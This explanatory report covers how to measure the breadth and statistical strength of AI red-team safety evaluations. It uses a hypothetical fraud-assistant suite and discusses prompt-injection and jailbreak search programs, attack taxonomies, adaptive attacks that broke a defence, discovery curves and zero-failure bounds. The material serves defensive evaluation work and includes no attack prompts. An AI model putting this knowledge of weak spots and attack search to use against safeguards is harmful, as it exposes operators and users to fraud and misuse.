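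When an adversary can find the weakest cell, the failure rate in that cell matters more than the average. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, make this argument about *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Let *R*<sub>*c*</sub> be the share of scenarios in which a system withstands the best attacks of class *c*. The system's robustness is the lowest *R*<sub>*c*</sub> over all classes. Testing only some of the classes can overstate robustness but cannot understate it, because the lowest value among those classes is never below the minimum over all of them.

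That assumes the tester measures each class accurately. With few tests per cell, the worst result may be partly bad luck. Suppose the operator runs ten tests in each of 60 cells, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. There is about a 50% chance that at least one cell will have three or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 30%. The operator should run new prompts in the cells that look worst before reporting their failure rates.

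A tester can also miss the class of inputs a model handles worst, even when free to use it. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 60% of scenarios, the model withstood an attacker that adapted to its responses. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model withstood the attacker in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, but evidently did not use it enough.

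How much the weakest cell matters depends on what the adversary knows and how often they can try. A weakness that takes 5,000 attempts to find is less urgent if the operator suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, the attacker knows the user's task, learns whether each attempt worked and can make several hundred attempts per scenario. They call this setup deliberately permissive and say their results don't estimate the risk in ordinary use or set an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could do. A claim about adversaries should state the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts.

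### Counting different failures

*Red teaming* is a search, by people or programs, for inputs on which a system fails. Researchers usually score an automated red team by its *attack success rate*, the share of targets on which at least one attempt works. A program can score well by repeating one trick. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the developers of the ASPIRE system compared a search that only refined known attacks with a search that only looked for new attacks. The first had a higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

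*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures breadth across 112 pairs, each combining one of 14 safety policies with one of eight languages. A program generates 10,000 prompts for each pair, and the paper counts the unique successes. A successful prompt is unique if it shares few two-word sequences with other successful prompts. Coverage is the share of pairs with more than 1,000 unique successes.

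Hu and colleagues count only cells where attacks succeed, whereas coverage in earlier sections meant the share of cells that a suite tests. A high figure therefore means that the red team is effective or the model is unsafe. A low figure is also ambiguous, because the attacks may have been poor. The threshold of 1,000 also makes the measure unsuitable for a claim that something never happens. A model that produced 900 unique failures in every pair would score zero, the same as a model that never failed. The fraud assistant's operator should count a cell as soon as one attack succeeds there.

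Hu and colleagues add two other measures. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts for each pair. Fidelity compares how predictable real users' prompts and the generated prompts are to a language model trained on real ones. The measures can conflict, because relying on a few effective strategies raises coverage but lowers diversity, and oddly phrased prompts may succeed even though no customer would write them. They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting examples for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will break its rules in ordinary use.

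Damianakis and Psounis count techniques instead of topics. Their taxonomy of prompt injections has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and an attacker covers a technique if at least one successful attack uses it. Their program, AutoPI, has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique and then rework the ones that fail. They also measure the distance between two successful attacks as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the sets of techniques used. The average over all pairs is 0 if every successful attack uses the same techniques and 1 if no two share a technique.

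AutoPI was compared with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. The other attackers included PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks, and CtH, a model trained to attack by trial and error.

| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques with a success, out of 34 | Mean distance between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
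| CtH | 87.4% | 21 | 0.33 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 0.60 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 | 0.75 |

CtH succeeded most often, but its successful attacks were the least varied, and over 99% of them used the same technique. A developer who blocked only that technique might see CtH's success rate collapse while most of the techniques AutoPI found still worked. Part of the difference in distance comes from how the attacks are labelled, because AutoPI's attacks tend to combine fewer techniques and small sets of techniques overlap less.

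Word-level diversity scores can miss repeated topics. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared their red-teaming program of the same name with CALM, a program whose developers had rewarded it for varied wording. The two had similar word-level diversity scores, 0.22 for RedTopic and 0.21 for CALM, but most of CALM's prompts were about assassins. Ding and colleagues therefore measured topic distance with embeddings from a safety classifier, which has learned to recognise types of harm. On this measure, RedTopic scored 0.14 and CALM 0.01.

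The result depends on the classifier. Ding and colleagues wanted prompts on many topics in one template to score higher than prompts on one topic in many templates. With the classifier they chose, the first group scored clearly higher, but with another they tried, the two groups scored about the same. Even a perfect topic measure would have limited use for the fraud suite, where form and language matter as much as the kind of fraud.

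### Using one taxonomy to write and score the tests

AutoPI's lead in breadth could be circular, because Damianakis and Psounis use their own taxonomy both to write AutoPI's attacks and to count the techniques in them. The fraud assistant's operator would have a similar problem if it wrote one prompt for each of its 3,600 cells and then reported 100% coverage of those cells. The figure would be 100% no matter which forms of request the table left out.

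To avoid crediting AutoPI with techniques that it requested but its attacks did not use, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label the text of each successful attack three times. They did not tell the model which program had written the attack or which technique the program had requested, and they counted a technique if at least two of the three labellings included it. In one set of AutoPI's successes, the labels included the requested technique for only 78% of attacks, which shows that they did not simply repeat the instructions.

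As a second check, the researchers compared equal numbers of successes, because a larger collection is more likely to include a rare technique. In random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner's 20.4 and CtH's 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was 2.5 techniques, down from nine in the full results. It grew to about five when the researchers left out scenarios that a standard published attack could break.

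Equal samples make the comparison fairer but still rely on the taxonomy. For a third check that does not rely on it, the researchers replaced the goal of each attack with a placeholder, computed embeddings, and calculated the mean distance and the Vendi score. With one embedding model, AutoPI and PIMiner had the same Vendi score, 9.7. With another, PIMiner led with 13.9, and no version of AutoPI scored above 11.8. On the scenarios that the standard attack could not break, AutoPI led with both models. The second model provides the more independent check, because Damianakis and Psounis had used the first in their work on the taxonomy.

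On a smaller benchmark, eight successful attacks from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, while eight from AutoPI covered 8.8. Each PIMiner attack combined about five techniques and each AutoPI attack fewer than two, so the number of techniques in a small sample partly reflects how complicated each attack is. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the toughest target, AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes and CtH's covered four, but AutoPI had only six successes and CtH only five.

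The evidence that AutoPI's attacks are unusually varied is fairly good for harder scenarios and weak elsewhere. None of the checks can reveal a technique that the taxonomy omits and no attacker tried. To find such techniques, the operator needs a list of fraud methods and request forms drawn up by people who have not seen the operator's own list. It can then label its prompts using the outside list and look for entries with no tests.

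### Testing on a form left out on purpose

Testers can imitate a form of request that nobody has thought of by withholding a known one. In *held-out-form testing*, the developer builds the suite or completes the safety training without one structural form, then tests on that form. This is a harder test than holding back some paraphrases of each template, because those paraphrases have the same forms as requests already used in training.

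Suppose the operator trains seven versions of a filter to block fraud requests. The first version's training data includes examples of all six request forms in the operator's table, and each of the other six versions leaves out a different form. The operator then tests all seven on new prompts. The results below are invented.

| Form of request | Missed by the filter trained on all forms | Missed by the filter trained without this form |
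|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1% | 2% |
| Letter to complete | 1% | 3% |
| Film script | 2% | 6% |
| Computer program | 1% | 9% |
| Question about a pasted document | 1% | 24% |
| Text to translate | 2% | 31% |

In the first column, the filter appears to miss almost nothing. The second column shows that the filter learned about letters from the other forms but needed examples of translations. A seventh form that the operator has not imagined could turn out like letters or like translations. The average of the second column, 12.5%, is not an estimate for unknown forms, because the operator did not choose the six forms at random from all possible forms. The 31% is a better warning, and the figure for a more unusual form could be even higher.

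The operator also has to leave out forms similar to the hidden one. A filter trained on short stories and stage plays may recognise a film script even if its training examples included none. The test also loses its value if the operator adjusts the filter until it passes, because the hidden form has then influenced the design. The operator controls only its own examples, and the underlying language model was probably trained on plenty of film scripts.

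Researchers have found failures of this sort in experiments on safety training. Damianakis and Psounis describe a 2026 experiment in which L. He and colleagues added automatically generated attacks, clustered on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of attacks from a family that the training did not include then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Dabas and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training examples fixed and found that models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the examples covered a wider range of skills. Anthropic reported that teaching early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise planted instructions in software tools' output made those versions more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted.

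Passing a held-out test also does not show that a model will resist an adversary, because the test's attacks are fixed in advance and an adversary keeps changing his approach until something works. The developers of a defence called SecAlign trained a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger types it had not seen. Other researchers later broke SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, with attacks that adapted to it. Hu and colleagues likewise report that their program remained effective after developers had trained a model to resist the attacks from an earlier round.

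### Discovery curves and the next new failure

The operator needs a way to decide when further searching by the red team is no longer worth the effort. A *discovery curve* plots the number of different kinds of failure found against the number of tests run or failures found. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, as the common kinds start to repeat.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that ecologists face the same problem when they sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. He applied their statistics to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer sends software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. His main hypothesis is that the species seen only once or twice hold nearly all the available information about those not yet seen.

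The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. Suppose the operator has recorded 40 failures of 12 kinds, six of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 40 failures at random and then finding it again. It would look new only if it were one of the six whose kind had appeared once.

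The 15% is the chance that the next failure, not the next test, will be of a new kind. If the 40 failures came from 4,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 6/4,000, or 0.15%. Both figures are rough because six is a small number, and both depend on how the operator sorts failures into kinds. If the operator counts every distinct prompt as a kind, all 40 failures are new and the 15% becomes 100%, whereas calling them all "fraud" makes it zero.

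The operator can also use these data to estimate roughly how many kinds remain undiscovered. Böhme uses the Chao1 formula, ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If three of the operator's 12 kinds have appeared exactly twice, the estimate is about six. The estimate is often too low when many kinds are very rare.

Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing on an image-reading software library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 execution paths, 447 of them only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. Twelve hours later, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Looking only at the time since the last discovery would have misled a tester, because that time was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second,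 although new paths had become much rarer.

None of the inputs made the library crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is still useful then, because it gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. An input that caused a crash would count as a new species, so a crash cannot be more likely than a new species. The fraud suite's 500 responses were all refusals, so the operator has no failures to sort but could sort the refusals by type. If two types each appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next response would be of a new type, including actual help with fraud, would be 2/500, or 0.4%. That estimate would apply only to more paraphrases of the same templates.

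One failure may also belong to several categories at once, such as a new kind of fraud in a new language. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that counting every category separately can give probabilities above 1. In their example, the 100th test reaches a large unexplored part of a program, and the number of elements seen only once rises from four to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives an estimated probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this reduced the estimate's typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

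### Why the estimate fails when the search changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. If the operator's red team writes only single messages, its estimate may fall almost to zero while long conversations remain untested. The estimate does not apply to a fraudster who tries long conversations, because he is sampling from a different population.

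For example, Damianakis and Psounis also ran a version of AutoPI that started from one strong known attack and kept rewriting it, for up to 601 attempts per scenario. It broke more scenarios than the version that tried every sub-technique. Its successes covered 20 techniques by the 100th attempt, and the next 500 attempts added none. On the same target, the other version covered 24 techniques by its 100th attempt and eventually reached 31.

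The estimate can also fail when the tester keeps the same program. Many fuzzers and red-teaming programs learn from earlier attempts, so a particular failure can become more likely as the search approaches it. In Böhme's example, ten minutes of fuzzing had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and the ecologists' method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the library.

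Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates remained reasonably accurate despite such learning. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed. They propose estimates that correct for this. The same objection applies to OpenAI's auditor agents, which change the task after each attempt.

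Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give a simple example of a stopping rule that ends a fuzzing run when it finds fewer than ten new program branches in 15 minutes. The fraud assistant's operator could apply a similar rule to each search method separately. When one method stops finding new kinds of failure, the operator switches to another, such as a human investigator or a program that works through the empty cells. If the new method soon finds new kinds, the earlier flat curve showed only the limits of the first method.

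### Random inputs first, targeted inputs later

Search methods can also differ in when they are most useful. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote tests for programming-contest problems. The agents saw the problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs being tested. One agent's tests exposed errors in 589 of 20,375 programs that the AtCoder contest site had accepted as correct. The official tests were better overall at catching programs already known to be wrong, so the two sets of tests complemented each other.

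On a separate collection of incorrect programs, the researchers compared an agent's tests with the same number of random inputs. They measured normalised coverage, which is based on the share of incorrect programs caught. A single random input reached 0.65, and a single agent input reached only 0.32. Later in the sequence, each additional agent input added about 0.026 and each additional random input only 0.004. The random inputs caught the common errors quickly and then mostly caught them again, while the agent's inputs kept catching programs that earlier ones had missed.

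The pattern did not hold on 41 recent problems from another site, Codeforces, where the agent's tests led at every suite size from one input to 60. The incorrect programs there had already passed each problem's published sample tests, which may have removed the easy errors that random inputs are good at finding. Xie and colleagues do not claim to know the reason, and they describe their evidence linking diversity to the later gains as associative, not causal.

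Contest programs also have exact correct answers, unlike an assistant's responses, but the operator can still make the same comparison on its own system. The operator can start with a few hundred cheap prompts drawn at random from its table, record each new kind of failure, and move the rest of the budget to targeted prompts when those produce more new kinds for the same money. If the assistant already refuses everything in the cheap set, as it refused all 500 original prompts, the operator can begin with the targeted prompts.

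## Calculating what a clean result supports

Even if the operator's tests find no failures, the assistant's failure rate may still be above zero. The operator can calculate how high that rate could plausibly be, but the answer depends on how many of the tests were independent and which requests they represent.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant fails on a share *p* of the requests in some population, and the operator tests *n* requests drawn from it independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For 500 tests, the bound is 0.6%, or about one in 167.

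The *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. With five tests, the rule gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

Researchers can also use the exact formula to plan a study. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, take the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. With six patients, the bound would be 32%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a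 treatment is harmless.

A 95% bound of 0.6% means that if the true rate were 0.6% or more, at most one in 20 such suites would give a clean result. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.6%.

The usual textbook interval is useless when there are no failures. It adds a margin to the observed failure rate based on how much the results vary, but with no failures they don't vary, so the interval is exactly 0% with no margin. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that this interval was among the least accurate for rates near 0 or 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval was among the better methods, and its one-sided version reduces to the formula above when there are no failures.

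The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader notices only 60% of failures, the upper bound after 500 apparent passes is 0.6% for noticed failures and about 1% for all failures.

### Correlated prompts

The 500 fraud prompts are not independent, because an assistant that answers one paraphrase of a template is more likely to answer the others. Let *p* be the failure rate and *r* the correlation between the pass or fail results of two prompts from the same template. If one prompt fails, the chance that another from its template fails is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% if *r* is 0, about 11% if *r* is 0.1, and 100% if *r* is 1.

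If each failure scores 1 and each pass scores 0, one score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the *m* scores in a group were independent, their total would have a variance of *mp*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance *mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

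The table applies this to the fraud suite, where *m* is 25.

| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 38 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 14% | 14% |

The last column is included because putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls it a heuristic because the design effect adjusts the variance, not the probability of a clean result. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each template has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution.

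For this suite, the beta-binomial bounds are lower in the middle rows, but they depend on the shape of the curve. If some templates never fail and the rest all fail at the same rate, the bounds are about 1.7% and 7.5%, close to those from the effective sample size. The operator cannot tell from a clean result which model is right, so the higher figures are safer. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* similarly warns that the usual formulas for grouped data fail for rates near 0 or 1, and that nobody has checked how well the alternatives in its own software perform on grouped data.

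Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose the tester had written 310 paraphrases of one template and ten of each of the other 19. The total is still 500 and the average group still has 25 prompts, but *m* becomes 196. With *r* at 0.1, the effective sample size falls from 147 to about 24.

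Writing more paraphrases cannot make up for a shortage of templates. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that any number of observations from a single correlated group are worth at most 1/*r* independent ones. Twenty templates are therefore worth at most 20/*r* independent inputs, which is 200 if *r* is 0.1 and 40 if *r* is 0.5. A bound of 1% requires 299 independent inputs. The next table shows how many prompts the operator would need to reach that bound if *r* is 0.1.

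| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 299 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 50 | 14 | 700 |
| 30 | 2,691 | 80,730 |
| 29 or fewer | No number is enough | |

### Finding a value for the correlation

The operator cannot estimate *r* from the fraud suite because the suite produced no failures. The estimate compares how often two prompts in a group fail together with how often they would by chance, and here both are zero. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, handles related items by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random and recalculating the score, but with no failures every draw gives a perfect score.

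The operator has to use evidence from elsewhere, and published values of the correlation vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They estimate that the questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between questions from the same rule. The top three models scored within a point of each other, and tests that accounted for the grouping could not distinguish them.

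Items that share only a broad subject are much less alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark, into its 14 subjects and measured how strongly the score differences between pairs of models were correlated within each subject. The median correlation was 0.001. But each subject had about 859 questions, so for one pair of models a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5.

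The fraud suite's paraphrases are probably closer to the maintenance questions than to the exam subjects. In the OpenSafeIntent experiments with five wordings of each ambiguous request, the share of sets with mixed results implies a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.8. This estimate is somewhat too high for a single model because it pools 20 models with different failure rates. None of these studies measured rare failures on openly criminal requests, where the correlation may be different.

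The operator can get a more relevant estimate by running the suite on an earlier version of the assistant that fails more often. Even if its grader also gives each response a harm score, the operator should calculate *r* from pass or fail results, because two prompts can have uncorrelated scores overall and still tend to cross a threshold together. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions and found almost no correlation between scores for questions on the same paragraph (−0.003). When he recorded only whether each score was in the top tenth, the correlation was 0.064.

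Without a good estimate, the cautious choice is to assume that *r* is 1 and count the suite as 20 tests.

### The inputs that a bound describes

The bounds of 0.6% and 14% can both be correct because the first describes the assistant's performance on these fixed prompts and the second describes its performance on similar prompts. NIST draws the same distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy.

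The 0.6% bound holds for these 500 prompts however similar they are, provided that the assistant generated each response independently. The formula assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. If the rates differ but their average is the same, 500 passes are less likely, so the bound still holds. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that if the operator sent the same prompts again, the assistant would fail on less than 0.6% of them on average. Correlation matters when the operator wants to draw conclusions about new templates, because the result then also depends on which 20 templates happened to be in the suite.

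*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, gives results for 22 models on three benchmarks, which covered advanced science questions, varied reasoning tasks and general knowledge in several languages. For the science questions, the margins of error were wider for accuracy on similar questions than for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The common method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid margins for accuracy on similar questions but unnecessarily wide ones for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

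NIST also used *generalized linear mixed models*, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. These gave narrower margins of error for accuracy on similar items but rest on more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results for the tables varied more from question to question, while results for the arguments varied more when an AI model answered the same question again. According to NIST, evaluators rarely use these statistical models.

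An evaluator whose results resemble those for the tables would learn more from asking new questions, while one whose results resemble those for the arguments would learn more from repeating old ones. The method requires some failures, so the fraud assistant's operator cannot use it to choose between the two.

Even the 14% bound applies only to requests like those the 20 templates represent. The calculation treats the templates as a random sample from the target population, but the tester made them up, and an assistant that helps everyone who writes in Portuguese would still pass the whole suite. Kaur makes the general point that even if all the failures lie in a region the test almost never reaches, nearly all real requests can come from that region. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

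Kaur also compared two well-known suites with ordinary conversations. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to 9,089 real messages from a public collection. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison does not show how closely the suites resemble real criminals' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection that could be used to measure this.

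### Breadth and depth

The operator can fix the first problem by sampling real requests, but it still has to decide how to spread its tests. Suppose it divides the requests into 60 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of fraud and six request forms. It draws five independent requests from each cell, and the assistant refuses all 300. If every cell counts equally, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is about 1%. For any single cell, the bound is 45% because it is based on only five tests.

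The next table compares this with other ways to use 300 tests, all of which pass.

| Cells tested | Tests in each | Bound on the average over tested cells | Bound on each tested cell | Cells with no bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 1% | 45% | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 1% | 18% | 40 |
| 6 | 50 | 1% | 5.8% | 54 |
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 1% | 59 |

Testing broadly gives a useful bound on the average failure rate but only weak bounds on the rates in individual cells. A cell where the assistant fails 45% of the time adds only 0.75 percentage points to an average over 60 cells, so it can go unnoticed. A fraudster can choose that cell, so a claim about adversaries depends on the bounds for individual cells. Running many tests in one cell gives a strong bound there but no bound for the others.

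To bound the failure rate at 1% in every cell, the operator needs 299 clean tests in each, or 17,940 in all. The operator can then apply the bound to all 60 cells at once. If any cell had a failure rate above 1%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all its tests, and the whole suite would be no more likely to pass. This argument does not cover an operator who finds failures in some cells and reports bounds only for the clean ones, because among 60 cells, a few with failure rates above 1% may pass all their tests by luck.

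The 1% average also assumes that all cells are equally common. If one cell accounts for 30% of real fraud requests, five clean tests there are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% in that cell, and those failures would be 13.5% of all fraud requests. Assigning tests in proportion to the cells' real shares restores the 1% bound for real requests, but it leaves the rare cells with few tests or none.

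An experiment with repeated prompts produced the same pattern. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes running 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, first five times each and then 150 times. Five runs were enough to measure the average, since 7.50% of Qwen's responses were unsafe with five runs and 7.54% with 150. But five runs were a poor test of individual prompts. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed five times out of five, 790 (16%) produced at least one unsafe response in the longer test. For Gemma, which failed much less often, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

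### Rare failures

Even perfectly independent tests may be too few when the failure is rare. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the evaluator has learned very little.

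| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests are all clean | Clean tests needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean tests needed to favour half that rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur examined eight published suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and none has enough for 0.1%. Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 tests, even a clean result would not favour the lower rate by 2 to 1 for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. In that range, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

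Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumed, since few developers publish measured ones. The calculations also treat every prompt as independent. AdvBench's 520 prompts are so repetitive that they amount to fewer than 520 independent tests, so a clean result on AdvBench supports less than the table suggests.

The same analysis applies to single failures. With 520 tests, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.13%. When the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced more failures. These results apply only to claims about rates.

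### What counts as one test

All these formulas require a count of independent tests. If an expert red-teamer sends the assistant 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one test because the messages depend on one another. A second test requires starting again with a different person or a fresh program.

One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a red team gets harmful help from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. Its failure against a new system is then nine times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. A fixed suite aimed at a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the red team also succeeds against 85% of the safe systems, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one.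 The operator needs to know both success rates. It can estimate the rate for unsafe systems by testing the red team against an earlier version of the assistant that is known to help with fraud. The rate for safe systems is harder to estimate, because the operator needs a system it already has good reason to consider safe.

Developers' own reports can leave it unclear what counts as one test. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes a test on 328 prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one test gives a failure rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five, the failure rate per response was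 between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Users receive single responses, so they would want to know the rate per response. The card mentions that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. Responses to the same prompt were therefore correlated, and the 1,640 responses provided less information than 1,640 independent tests would have. Anthropic could have settled both questions by publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

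## Writing and checking a coverage claim

Readers can repeat calculations like those for Claude 2 only if the developer publishes the counts. They also need to know what the developer thinks the counts show. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations the way scientists read papers in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Developers often don't explain which claims their results support. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining why the results indicate safety.

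### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published an initial draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on choosing automated benchmarks for language models, running them and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it called the practices preliminary and asked for comments by 31 March. An international group of evaluation bodies was still citing the initial draft in July. In November, NIST sought comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people with tasks, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

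*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, acknowledge what they have left out, and read test items by hand where possible. It also distinguishes a test's diversity from its size. Diversity supports broader inferences and makes a quirk shared by many items less likely to affect the results, while the number of items affects statistical power. By this standard, the fraud suite is large but not diverse.

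However, the Network's guidance doesn't cover tests like the fraud suite. It leaves out red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses requests, and doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends covering rare cases, different severities of harm, conversational and question-and-answer formats, direct and indirect requests, harmless and malicious users, and both novices and experts. It suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The fraud suite has more than enough prompts, but it lacks almost all of the recommended variety.

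Those minimums are also low for a safety claim. Even if all the prompts are independent and the assistant passes every one, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% with 30 prompts and 1.5% with 200. IMDA tells testers to look harder for rare cases when the risk is high, and to add red teaming because fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to long conversations.

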